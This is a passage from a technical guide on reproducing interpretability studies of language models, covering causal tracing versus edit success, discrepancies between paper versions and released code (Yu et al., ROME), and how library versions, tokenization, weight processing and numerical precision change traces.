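rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, edits would be most successful at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

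The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for a trace to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at that one layer. Other tasks and editing methods left more variation to explain, but the trace still added little.

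| Task | Editing method | Explained by layer | Explained by layer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase the true fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the true fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Produce the true fact from a noisy subject | Fine-tuning, one layer | 69.7% | 72.4% |
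| Produce the true fact from a noisy subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last task most resembles causal tracing, because the subject is noisy and the goal is to restore the right answer. Even there, the trace explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone, which is about 9% of what that choice had left unexplained. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, for a localisation method that sets activations to zero, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

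Hase and colleagues suggest that a trace shows where activations carry information about the answer, while an edit's success depends on where new information can override the old. Many layers might be able to store a fact even if only some of them do. The researchers still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME makes its edits.

The best layer also depends on the definition of success. Early and middle layers did better overall on the main measures, which cover the edited prompt, its paraphrases and similar subjects. Later layers were generally better at preserving the model's other output about the edited subject.

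The model had all 652 facts right before the edits, so the study did not repair any errors. However, correcting an error also means replacing the model's current answer with a new one. If an edit at layer 6 changes "Portland" to "Seattle", it shows that layer 6 can supply the right city, but not that layer 6 was responsible for the wrong one.

### A repair based on a trace

Yu and colleagues did try to repair real errors. They fine-tuned three models on questions that each had answered wrongly, adding an extra term to the usual training objective. The extra term applies the logit lens to the outputs of chosen layers:

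L = − Σ log p_MLP(right) − Σ log [p_attention(right) / p_attention(wrong)]

Training lowers L by making the right answer more probable in the MLP outputs, and more probable than the model's original wrong answer in the attention outputs. The first sum in L addresses enrichment and the second addresses extraction.

Effectiveness was measured by how many GPT-4 paraphrases of the training questions the model now answered correctly. Specificity was measured by how many questions the model had originally answered correctly and still got right.

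| Model and questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: effectiveness / specificity | With the extra term: effectiveness / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 41.8% / 82.3% | 47.6% / 95.5% |
| Pythia, Natural Questions | 37.9% / 89.9% | 46.9% / 92.4% |
| GPT-J, Natural Questions | 34.4% / 86.0% | 43.8% / 89.4% |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 44.1% / 96.5% | 48.2% / 95.6% |
| Pythia, TruthfulQA | 34.7% / 96.7% | 45.9% / 93.5% |
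| GPT-J, TruthfulQA | 46.0% / 92.3% | 49.7% / 95.8% |

Effectiveness improved in all six cases, by 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points. Specificity improved in four and fell slightly in two. The method therefore looks useful as a form of fine-tuning, but the gains don't show that the trace found the right location.

One reason is that the repair did not target the sites the trace had identified. The trace of enrichment errors pointed to MLPs in the lower layers, but the extra term used layers 20 to 25 for both MLPs and attention, well above the middle of all three models. Yu and colleagues chose these layers because the logit lens showed that MLPs and attention write the most information about the right answer there.

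The layers in the formula also may not be the ones that change most. Training can change a layer's output by updating that layer's weights or those of any earlier layer, and the paper does not mention restricting updates to particular layers. Comparing the weights before and after training would show which layers the repair changed most.

The extra term also specifies the wrong answer to avoid and applies the training signal at several depths, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Either difference could improve results at other layers too, but the paper reports no test of the term there.

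Every test question is a paraphrase of a training question, so the effectiveness score mainly measures whether the model learned the answers it was taught. If its recall process were repaired, the model should also do better on facts that were not in the training set. Testing it on other questions it originally answered wrongly would show whether it does.

A stronger experiment would test enrichment and extraction errors separately. For each kind, the researcher would apply the same training term in three separate runs, updating only the lower MLPs, only upper attention, or only randomly chosen layers. If the traces locate the faults correctly, training lower MLPs should work better for enrichment errors, and training upper attention should work better for extraction errors. If one site works best for both, the more likely explanation is that it is easy to train.

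## Differences between paper versions and released code

A researcher repeating a tracing study first has to decide which description of it to follow, because authors may change the models, formulas and definitions between a preprint and the published paper, and their code may compute something other than the printed equation. The study of factual errors by Yu and colleagues changed between versions, and in the editing method ROME, a small mismatch in the code did a lot of damage.

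### Two versions of one study

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) first described their study in a preprint titled *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*. In a later preprint, they changed the title, replaced one of the models and changed most steps of the method. The proceedings version agrees with the later preprint on every point below, so one column covers both.

In the table, y, y′ and y″ are again the log ratios of the wrong answer to the right one before noise, after noise and after the patch. (The first version writes y* for y′.)

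| | First version | Later version and proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2 7B (chat), GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | Llama-2 7B (chat), GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B |
| Llama-2 errors | 6,097 | 25,478 |
| Accepted answers | The recorded object, or any other that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation | The recorded object only, in relations with one object per subject |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | Three times that of the embeddings (main text) or 1 (appendix) |
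| Tokens that receive noise | The whole prompt (main text) or the first subject token (appendix) | The whole subject (main text) or its first token (appendix) |
| Noise draws kept | y′ below y | y′ below 1 (main text) or below y (appendix) |
| Effect of a site | y″ − y′ | y″ − y |
| Subject token used for the early site | First | Last |
| Components traced at the end of the prompt | Attention and MLPs | Attention |
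| Rule for dividing the errors | Whether lower or upper layers have the larger average effect | Whether the right answer reaches the top 1% under the logit lens |
| Llama-2 shares | 31.9% early-site, 68.1% late-site | 22.1% enrichment, 77.9% extraction |

The two pairs of figures in the last row describe different errors divided by different rules, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. The first version accepts both "Kagawa" and "Japan" as the location of Marugame, for example, because Wikidata lists both. The later version has no such list, so a true but broader answer can count as an error, but it excludes relations such as shared borders and twin cities, where one subject has many correct objects.

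The first version also states its rule for dividing errors in two different ways. The main text averages attention and MLP effects together, separately for the lower and upper layers. A caption for GPT-J instead compares attention in the upper half of the model with MLPs in the lower half. An error with strong effects in upper MLPs could be classified as late-site under one rule and early-site under the other.

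The first version sorts errors by the size of their causal effects, then shows that early-site errors have larger effects in lower layers. This is circular because the sorting itself produces much of that pattern. The later version fixes this by switching to the logit lens to define the groups, so the causal trace is a separate test of whether they differ.

Each version has one independent check that the other lacks, and the first version's check concerns what the MLPs contain. A method closely related to the logit lens showed that lower MLPs contributed about as much towards the right answer in late-site errors as in correct answers, but much less in early-site errors. The sorting rule did not guarantee this result. The later version reports a similar pattern for enrichment errors, but that pattern largely follows from how those errors are defined.

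The change of subject token matters most for long names. In "Pietro Mennea", the first token is "Piet", and its activations cannot depend on the rest of the name because tokens cannot attend to later ones. An effect there is therefore very unlikely to come from recalling facts about Mennea. If the noise is also on that token, restoring its lower-layer activations may only repair some of the damage before later positions attend to it. The last subject token is a better place to look for enrichment.

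The first version reports large effects for upper-layer MLPs at the end of the prompt and presents them as an additional source of errors. The later version, published in the proceedings, drops this finding without evidence against it. It attributes extraction errors to upper attention alone, but its trace excluded these MLPs. A researcher who reads only the proceedings would have no reason to test them.

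### How the formula changed

Suppose y is 2 on the intact prompt, noise lowers it to −1, and patching one activation from the wrong run raises it to 0.5. The first version's formula gives 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so patching restored half of the preference for the wrong answer that noise had removed. The later formula gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

| Influence of the patched site | y″ | First version, y″ − y′ | Later version, y″ − y |
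|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the whole error | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Restores half of it | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Restores a little of it | −0.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| None | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The two columns always differ by y − y′, which is 3 here. This difference is the same for every site on a given prompt and noise draw, so the sites have the same order in both columns. The order also stays the same after averaging, provided that every site is tested on the same prompts and draws. The first version's division into early-site and late-site errors would not change either, because it subtracts one average effect from another and the constant cancels.

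Other uses of the numbers give different results under the two formulas. Zero means that a site has no influence under the earlier formula, but that it accounts for the whole error under the later one. Ranking sites by absolute value under the later formula therefore puts the site with no influence first.

Comparisons between groups also change. Suppose a site restores 1.5 in both kinds of error, but noise lowers y by 3 for enrichment errors and by 9 for extraction errors. The first formula gives 1.5 for both groups, while the later one gives −1.5 and −7.5, a difference that comes entirely from the noise.

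The paper also describes the opposite patch, from the corrected run into the intact one. The later formula would suit that patch, where y is the right baseline and a correction gives a negative value.

Yu and colleagues may have reversed the experiment without updating their description of the runs, or kept the experiment and misprinted the formula. The first version was already unclear, because they called y″ − y′ a decrease in hallucination even though a positive value means that the patch made the wrong answer more likely.

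The later rule for keeping noise draws fixes one weakness of the first version's rule but introduces another. It accepts a draw that raises y from 0.8 to 0.9, even though this makes the error worse. The first version's rule would reject that draw but accept one that lowers y only from 12 to 11. Requiring y′ to be below 0 would avoid both problems for any error with a positive y.

### Text that outlived the experiment

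Some contradictions in the later version come from sentences left over from the first version, such as the claim that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors.

| Version | Models | Entropy, early-site or enrichment errors | Entropy, late-site or extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama-2 | 4.39 | 4.17 |
| Later and proceedings | Average of three | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Higher entropy means less certainty, so the claim matched the original figures. The new figures reverse the order, but the claim stayed the same, and the proceedings repeat both the new figures and the claim. The models, the errors and the rule for dividing the errors also changed, so the reversal does not show that the original result for Llama-2 was wrong.

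The appendix on noise also changed between versions. In the first version, Yu and colleagues say they raised the noise's standard deviation to 1 because the level Meng and colleagues had used, about 0.15, was often too weak to change the balance between the two answers. The main text of the later version returns to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The appendix no longer includes the sentence rejecting that level, but it still gives the value of 1.

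For GPT-J, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is 40 times the level that Meng and colleagues used, so a reproduction that follows the appendix will corrupt the prompt far more than one that follows the main text.

Both appendices also report the same share of draws that lowered y and the same average drop. These figures would be unlikely to stay exactly the same after the models, errors and noise level changed, so they probably describe the original experiment. If so, they are a poor basis for judging the effects in the later heat maps.

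It is unclear which model produced some of the paper's example errors. The first version lists "April" for where Korrespodent was formed, "Japan" for the origin of mantecadas and "New" for Asprey's headquarters as errors by GPT-2 XL, but the later version attributes the same three answers to Llama-2. Two of the later version's other three examples concern a place of birth, which is not among the 12 relations that the paper lists for its dataset.

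The revision also replaced two experiments with a fine-tuning method for repairing errors. One followed Pythia-1.4B through 32 training checkpoints and found that upper-layer attention learned to pick out right answers only after the lower-layer MLPs had matured. The other used causal effects in GPT-2 XL to predict whether an answer is wrong. A citation to "Yu et al. 2024" can therefore refer to quite different evidence, depending on the version.

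The prediction experiment shows why even a dropped result needs checking against its code. Classifiers based on causal effects were 70.7% accurate on ParaRel, compared with 69.9% for the best alternative. On Natural Questions the figures were 69.8% and 68.3%, and on TruthfulQA 60.8% and 60.1%. To save computing time, Yu and colleagues estimated the effects with attribution patching, which should multiply a neuron's gradient by the change in its activation. The printed formula is instead

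estimated effect = g(z′) · (y − y′)

where g(z′) is the neuron's gradient in the noisy run. Here every neuron on a prompt is multiplied by the same change in the output, so a neuron whose activation did not change at all can still receive a large score. The surrounding prose describes the usual method, so this may be only a misprint.

The size of the classifier's input is also unclear. Yu and colleagues describe joining the scores for each neuron in three types of component across 48 layers into a list of 4,800 numbers. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 entries, so three components at 48 layers would give 230,400 numbers. A length of 4,800 would fit if each component's scores were combined across layers, but they do not explain how this was done.

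The first version and the proceedings version link to the same code repository, but neither specifies the commit used to produce its figures. The commit matters because the text of the proceedings version allows two noise levels, two sets of noisy tokens, two rules for which draws to keep and three interpretations of the effect. Someone reproducing the work could choose any of 24 combinations and cite a sentence from the paper for each choice.

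### A mismatch in the ROME code

ROME changes a fact by adding a matrix Δ to the output matrix W₀ of one MLP. The MLP's inner vector at the end of the subject acts as a key, k, and the output that should produce the new answer is the value, v. To help the edit work in different contexts, Meng and colleagues average k over copies of the prompt with random text in front. The published update is

Δ = (v − W₀k) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

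where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code computes something else:

Δ = (v − W₀k°) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

Here k° is the key for the original prompt without any random text. The code therefore uses the averaged key in two places and the unaveraged key in the other two.

The edited matrix maps k exactly to the target value v under the published equation, and maps k° exactly to v under the released code. A test that checks only whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt is therefore unlikely to reveal the mismatch.

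The published denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive because the same key appears on both sides. The denominator in the code compares two different keys, so it can be negative, or close enough to zero to make the change very large. In an invented example where C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.1, 1), the published denominator is 1 and the one in the code is 0.1. If v − W₀k and v − W₀k° have the same length, the code makes a change ten times as large.

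Gupta and colleagues were studying "disabling edits", single edits after which a model repeats one word and loses its other abilities. These edits had unusually large values of Δ. The researchers first looked for an explanation in ROME's training objective. When they found none, they compared the equation with the code.

They tested two corrections on facts from CounterFact. One always uses the averaged key, as in the published equation, and the other always uses the original prompt's key. The score below combines how often the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, how often it is on paraphrases, and how well the edit preserves related facts.

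| Update | 5,000 separate edits, GPT-2 XL | 5,000 separate edits, GPT-J | 5,000 successive edits, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 89.35 | 89.32 | 57.53 |
| Averaged key throughout | 89.18 | 92.22 | 80.20 |
| Original prompt's key throughout | 87.15 | 91.42 | 75.64 |

Both corrections prevented the sudden collapse, which suggests that the cause was mixing the keys rather than choosing one particular key.

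The mismatch between the published equation and the released code is much more visible in some tests than in others. In a reproduction with separate edits in GPT-2 XL, the released code would have performed slightly better than the published equation. With successive edits in GPT-J, the new answer ranked above the old one on 62.4% of edited prompts with the released code and on 97.9% with the published equation.

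Some damage remained after the correction. With the averaged key, the score for related facts was 80.6 after separate edits but 59.5 after 5,000 successive edits. Gupta and colleagues regard this gradual decline as a limitation of ROME itself.

The mismatch is in the editing code, so it does not affect the causal traces that Meng and colleagues published. It probably matters little for studies that edit one fact at a time, such as the one by Hase and colleagues, though a few disabling edits could still distort an average. A study that applies many edits to the same model should state which update it used.

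A direct test would have caught the mismatch. After an edit, the new matrix multiplied by the averaged key should equal v. This holds for the published equation but generally not for the released code. Most methods with a printed equation allow a similar test on a small example with known numbers.

### A method that changed under the same name

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a model gives a wrong answer. Many of the test prompts depend on an ambiguous word, such as "trunk" in a sentence about a forest, so the errors are mostly in using context rather than in recalling facts. The method has the same name in both versions of the paper, but its steps differ.

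| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the explanation | A combination of causal path tracing, Patchscopes (which has a model put an activation into words) and a search for influential parts of the prompt | The top words under the logit lens at each layer, linked by the effect of replacing one prompt token |
| Account of errors | A fast pathway based on association overrides a slower one based on context | The activation drifts towards words that often occur together in training |
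| Measure linked to errors | Strength of the contextual pathway | Share of the activation's alignment that goes to words fitting the context |

Both versions report an average faithfulness score of 0.71 and a correlation of −0.863 between the measure and the rate of errors. A new measure would be unlikely to give the same correlation to three decimal places. Without the underlying values, a reader can't tell whether the two measures are equivalent or the correlation was calculated with only one of them.

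The later measure's correlation with errors adds little evidence that the drift causes them, because this measure would correlate with errors in any case. At the final layer, it depends on the same vector that determines the answer. When a model is about to give the wrong meaning of "trunk", that vector will usually align with words for that meaning.

The validation of the faithfulness score also seems to apply to an earlier metric, not the judgements that Bhatia and colleagues now report. In the later main text, language models judge each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10. The appendix reports a correlation of 0.92 between such judges and "our metric", which includes a component for agreement with the model's written reasoning. The later scoring instructions contain no such component.

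The links between words are also described in two ways. One passage bases them on similarity between the model's word vectors, which requires no further runs. The detailed procedure replaces a token, runs the model again, and measures how far another word's probability falls. Only the detailed procedure is an intervention, so a reproduction based on vector similarity would not be causal tracing.

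### What to record

The records below would make most of these problems visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes.

| Record | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paper version | Version number, date and a copy of the file | Did the study use y″ − y′ or y″ − y? |
| Code commit | The full commit identifier and any changes not yet committed | Which ROME update ran? |
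| Dataset hash | Hashes of the original file and of the final prompt list, with the number of prompts in each | Did the study trace the 6,097 errors or the 25,478? |
| Settings | Noise level, noisy tokens and patched sites, as printed by the program during the run | Did the noise have a standard deviation of 1 or three times that of the embeddings? |
| Raw measurements | y, y′, y″ and the log-probability of each answer, for every prompt, draw and site | Would another formula change the conclusion? |
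| Deviations | Every difference from the paper or its code, with the reason and the date | Did the researcher choose the change before seeing the results? |

Hashes should cover the prompt list after filtering, because two researchers can start from the same ParaRel file and trace different errors. Reordering the prompts also changes the hash, so the list should have a fixed order before hashing.

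The raw measurements y, y′ and y″ are worth saving because a researcher can then apply either of Yu and colleagues' formulas in seconds, without rerunning the whole trace as they would if only the final effects were saved. Saved values can't correct a patch that ran in the wrong direction, so the record should also include which run supplied the activation and which run received it.

When a paper and its code differ, the researcher should run both versions on the pilot prompts and choose one before the main test. An entry in the list of deviations might read: "The main text sets the noise to three standard deviations and the appendix sets it to 1. We used three standard deviations. On 20 pilot prompts, the strongest layer was the same at both levels, but the effects were half as large." If the strongest layer had changed, the main study would need to report results for both levels.

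## Differences in software, model files and numerical precision

Even when a paper and its code agree, the same script can produce a different trace a year later, because new releases of the libraries it uses can change how they load the model, split the prompt into tokens or give access to activations. Some of these changes stop the program with an error, but others let it finish and show up only as a different heat map.

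### Original code and rewritten models

Researchers usually download models from Hugging Face, a company whose Transformers library contains the code for running them. To read or change activations, they can attach hooks to that code. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a given component. The NNsight library uses hooks, whereas TransformerLens, until version 3, rewrote every model in one common form.

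Dumas (2025) compares rewriting models in a common format with adding hooks to their original code. In a rewritten model, the same component has the same name in GPT-2 and Llama, so one script works for both. But someone has to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and the copy may differ slightly from the original. Hooks on the original code preserve its exact behaviour, but component names vary between models. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Dumas's library, nnterp, builds on NNsight and gives these components common names without rewriting the model.

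Dumas reports that rewritten models introduce a numerical mismatch, but gives no figure for it. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral in 16-bit arithmetic, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is far smaller than most effects worth reporting. However, a tiny error can make a mixture-of-experts model select a different expert, so a few prompts may have much larger errors.

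This comparison is partly out of date because *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new way of loading models that keeps Hugging Face's code and attaches hooks to it. The rewritten models remain available throughout version 3, so readers can't tell which kind of model was used if a paper names only "TransformerLens".

When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers doesn't break the order of computation. These tests caught a change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. Llama and Qwen layers previously returned a tuple, a list-like container, with the activations as its first element, but in 4.54 they returned the activations directly. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments. A script that set the first element of a layer's output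 to zero would now change only the first prompt in a batch. With 20 prompts, the average effect would shrink to about a twentieth of its previous size.

Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, since a hook can pass all of them and still be in the wrong place. Comparing the output with that of the unmodified Hugging Face model also helps.

Software also affects which models researchers trace. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested how 11 models respond to redefined words, but patched only five, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Those were the models that TransformerLens loaded reliably and that were small enough for a full sweep.

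### Folded and centred weights

By default, the older TransformerLens loading function changes a model's weights to make them easier to analyse. The predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but some intermediate activations change.

LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. A linear layer usually follows. If x is the vector after the division, w and b are LayerNorm's weights and bias, and W and B are those of the linear layer, then

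(x diag(w) + b)W + B = x(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

where diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal. TransformerLens' *further comments* uses this equality to fold w and b into the linear layer. LayerNorm then outputs x instead of x diag(w) + b. A vector saved there before folding is therefore the wrong one to patch in afterwards.

Centring removes the mean from everything that components write to the residual stream. This doesn't change the output of a model with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean whenever a component reads the stream. For example, (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2). LayerNorm gives the same result for both, but the vector's length falls from 5.9 to 2.8. Centring the token embeddings can also lower their standard deviation, σ, but never raise it, so noise set to 3σ may be weaker in the processed model.

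Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the residual stream would change their predictions. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should therefore switch off centring when folding RMSNorm.

| Change to the weights | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | Residual-stream patches | LayerNorm's output |
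| Centring what components write | Patches between two runs of the same LayerNorm model | Vector lengths and angles, and σ |
| Centring the output matrix | Probabilities and logit differences | The logit of a single answer |
| Folding attention's value biases | Patches of a head's output between runs | The effect of setting a head's output to zero |

Centring the output matrix subtracts the vocabulary's average logit from every logit. If a patch raises the logit of "Seattle" from 10 to 12 and the average logit from 0 to 1, the gain for "Seattle" is 2 in the original model but 1 in the centred one.

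The value bias adds a constant to each head's output on every prompt. Folding moves this constant to the attention layer's output bias, outside the head. If a head contributes 0.8 to the logit difference, including 0.3 from the constant, setting the head's output to zero removes 0.8 before folding and 0.5 after. Patching the head between runs gives the same result with or without folding, because both runs contain the constant.

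According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the biggest behavioural change in version 3 is that weights are no longer processed automatically. The new loading function leaves them unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which Anayo-Ezikeoha did in the Galway pilot. Without that call, a script converted to version 3 could give the same predictions as before but different results when heads are disabled.

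### A patch on the wrong token

Some tools add a special start-of-text token to every prompt and others don't. In a GPT-2 XL prompt, for example, the added token moves all the other tokens along by one position.

| Position | Without the extra token | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | start of text |
| 1 | Space | The |
| 2 | Need | Space |
| 3 | le | Need |
| 4 | is | le |
| 5 | in | is |
| 6 | downtown | in |
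| 7 | – | downtown |

A script that patches position 3 as the last subject token will now patch "Need", where the model has processed only part of the name. If the script also adds noise at positions 1 to 3, "le" receives none. The heat map may still show a peak, so the error is easy to miss.

Counting from the end keeps "le" at position −4 here, but fails when the program pads shorter prompts in a batch on the right. Locating the subject separately in each tokenized prompt is safer. The start-of-text token also needs care in averages. According to *residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward*, it behaves differently from other tokens in GPT-2 XL, and the post's averaged plots exclude it.

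The way a tokenizer splits an answer can cause a similar error. Qwen2 1.5B splits several of Marín's answers into more than one token, so the code read from the middle of an answer. The model appeared to give right and wrong answers equal weight at every layer. Marín considers the tokenizer a plausible cause and excludes the result, which could have been mistaken for evidence that a small model doesn't process facts.

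The same answer can have two possible first tokens, one with a leading space and one without. The prompt tool in nnterp tracks both, whereas Meng and colleagues scored only the version with the space, so the probabilities are not directly comparable.

Tokenizers also change between releases. Transformers used to maintain separate "slow" and "fast" versions of many tokenizers. Version 5 replaced these with a new design and a single fast backend (Hugging Face, *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, 2025). Researchers can save the token IDs for each prompt to check that it is still split the same way.

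### Layer numbers that differ by one

A model with 40 layers has 41 residual-stream states, counting the embeddings as the first. Hugging Face numbers these states from 0, so state 17 is the output of layer 16 and the input to layer 17. Code that saves state 17 and patches it into the output of layer 17 therefore inserts it one layer too late.

Marín's attention results, for example, include 41 layers for LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40, and one too many for each of the other six models. Embeddings have no attention, so the extra entry can't be an attention layer, and the reader can't tell whether the numbering starts in the right place. For patching, Marín's corrected code saves and replaces activations through the same hook, so there is no need to match two numbering systems.

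A layer number can also refer to several places in a model. Wang distinguishes a layer's input, its output, and the point between its attention and MLP. The site chosen in Gemma-2-2B was this middle point in layer 12, so "layer 12" alone would not identify it.

In many Hugging Face models, the last hidden state returned has already passed through the final normalisation, so applying the logit lens to it in the usual way would normalise it twice.

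### Precision, batch size and hardware

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, and 16-bit formats round much more coarsely than 32-bit ones. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 covers a wider range of values than float16 but has fewer significant digits.

| Format | Gap between neighbouring values from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000002 |
| float16 | 0.016 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 |

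If a model outputs logits of about 20 in bfloat16, any difference between two of them is a multiple of 0.125. A patch with a true effect of 0.15 logits, about the size of the largest head effects in the Galway pilot, could appear to have an effect of 0, 0.125 or 0.25. Marín ran the models in float16 and converted the activations to 32 bits before analysing them. The conversion avoids further rounding but can't recover digits lost while the model was running.

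Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257. So (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Changing the batch size, the GPU or the attention kernel (the routine that computes attention) can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. For instance, reading attention weights through nnterp requires a slower kernel than the one a model might otherwise use. A study should use the same kernel for every run it compares.

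At 16-bit precision, batch size and hardware can change a model's text even when it always picks the most likely token, according to Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), cited in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). In their own small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same random seed, and none of the four comparable answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly.

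This problem usually affects causal traces less than long answers, because a trace usually measures one prediction, while one changed token in a long answer affects all the text that follows. But researchers often use generated answers to select the errors they trace, so a later run should reuse the frozen prompt list instead of selecting the errors again.

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same noise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of an environment for testing AI agents, using the same seed for each state's copies. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. In a causal trace, sampling one extra answer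 before drawing the noise would likewise shift every later draw. Saving the noise vectors avoids this.

### Breaking changes in library releases

In January 2026, Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* changed the default precision for loading models from 32 bits to the precision in which each model was saved. An unchanged script can therefore switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic after an update.

Requesting 32 bits explicitly should prevent this, but Hugging Face's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints* describes a bug that made AutoModel silently ignore such requests for some models, including Qwen3.5. The script should print the precision of the loaded weights as well as the requested precision.

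Version 5 also removed head masking, an option for turning off chosen attention heads. The same release lets all models accept extra arguments, so an old script that still passes a head mask may run without an error but leave every head on. Comparing the output with and without the mask would show whether this has happened.

| Release | Change | Possible result in an old script |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers 4.40 | Requesting hidden states adds internal hooks, according to Marín | Endless recursion or invalid numbers |
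| Transformers 4.54 | Llama and Qwen layers return activations directly | A patch changes the wrong part of the output |
| Transformers 5.0 | Saved precision becomes the default | Coarser rounding |
| Transformers 5.0 | Head masking ends | An error, or a mask with no effect |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | The new loading function doesn't process weights | Different intermediate activations |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | The new loading function drops four options, including those for multiple GPUs | An error if the script still uses them |

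Minor releases can break code too. According to Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, code that calls `self.rotary_fn` inside an attention module no longer works. Hugging Face moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week with version 5, and Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.2 on 6 November. "Transformers 5" is therefore too vague to identify the software used for a trace.

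### A mismatch caused by the wrong Python version

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reran a published analysis of AI agents. Their plan required all six result tables to match the originals byte for byte, but only four did. The other two contained confidence intervals calculated by random resampling.

They wrongly assumed that the resampling had no fixed seed and loosened the rule for those two tables. The tables would now pass if the estimates agreed, the intervals overlapped, and no interval changed from excluding zero to including it or the reverse. Both passed, but because the seed was fixed, random variation could not explain the mismatch.

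The rerun had used Python 3.10.8, although the package required at least 3.11. Under Python 3.12.13, all six tables matched exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest that the Python versions may have added numbers in different orders, but they didn't isolate the cause.

The largest difference was about 10⁻¹⁵, too small to affect the conclusions. The loosened rule was still a poor replacement, because the intervals could have overlapped even if the seed had changed or the data had contained a small error. Checking the supported Python versions first would have made the amendment unnecessary.

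### Recording the environment

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages install, but it may not cover everything the program uses. In the Galway pilot, installing TransformerLens added a second copy of the PyTorch library, which contributed to a conflict with the GPU software. Anayo-Ezikeoha fixed this by always using the copy supplied by Google Colab, the online service that ran the code. The script should therefore print the package versions it loads, along with the Python version, the GPU and its driver, and the attention kernel.

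Researchers should record the model version separately, because a model's files can change while its name stays the same. A revision hash identifies one exact version of the weights, tokenizer and settings on Hugging Face. Hashes of the downloaded files are also useful, but a copy saved again with Transformers 5 may have different hashes even if the weights are the same, because Transformers 5 combines some tokenizer files and splits large models into bigger pieces than earlier versions did.

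A new environment can be tested directly by comparing its activations with stored activations for about five prompts. The prompts should vary in length and include a long subject name. The record should contain their token IDs, noise vectors, and activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, and state whether the weights were folded or centred. This test complements the pilot checks, which can all pass in two environments that give different results.

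Tolerances for this test belong in the plan before the first comparison. The values below are illustrative starting points for a 32-bit study.

| Quantity | Largest acceptable difference |
|---|---|
| Token IDs and patched positions | None |
| Log-probability of each answer | 0.001 |
| Residual-stream vector | 0.1% of its length |
| Effect of a patch | One-tenth of the smallest effect that the study will interpret |

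The limit for vectors is a percentage because vector length grows roughly exponentially through the layers of GPT-2 XL. A fixed limit strict enough for early layers could reject harmless rounding differences in later ones.

In a 16-bit study, researchers can estimate how much variation to expect by rerunning the stored prompts with different batch sizes. If that variation is close in size to the effects being measured, they need to run the trace in 32-bit arithmetic. If a later run exceeds a tolerance, they should restore the original package versions one at a time to find the cause before considering a wider tolerance.

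## What independent reproductions found

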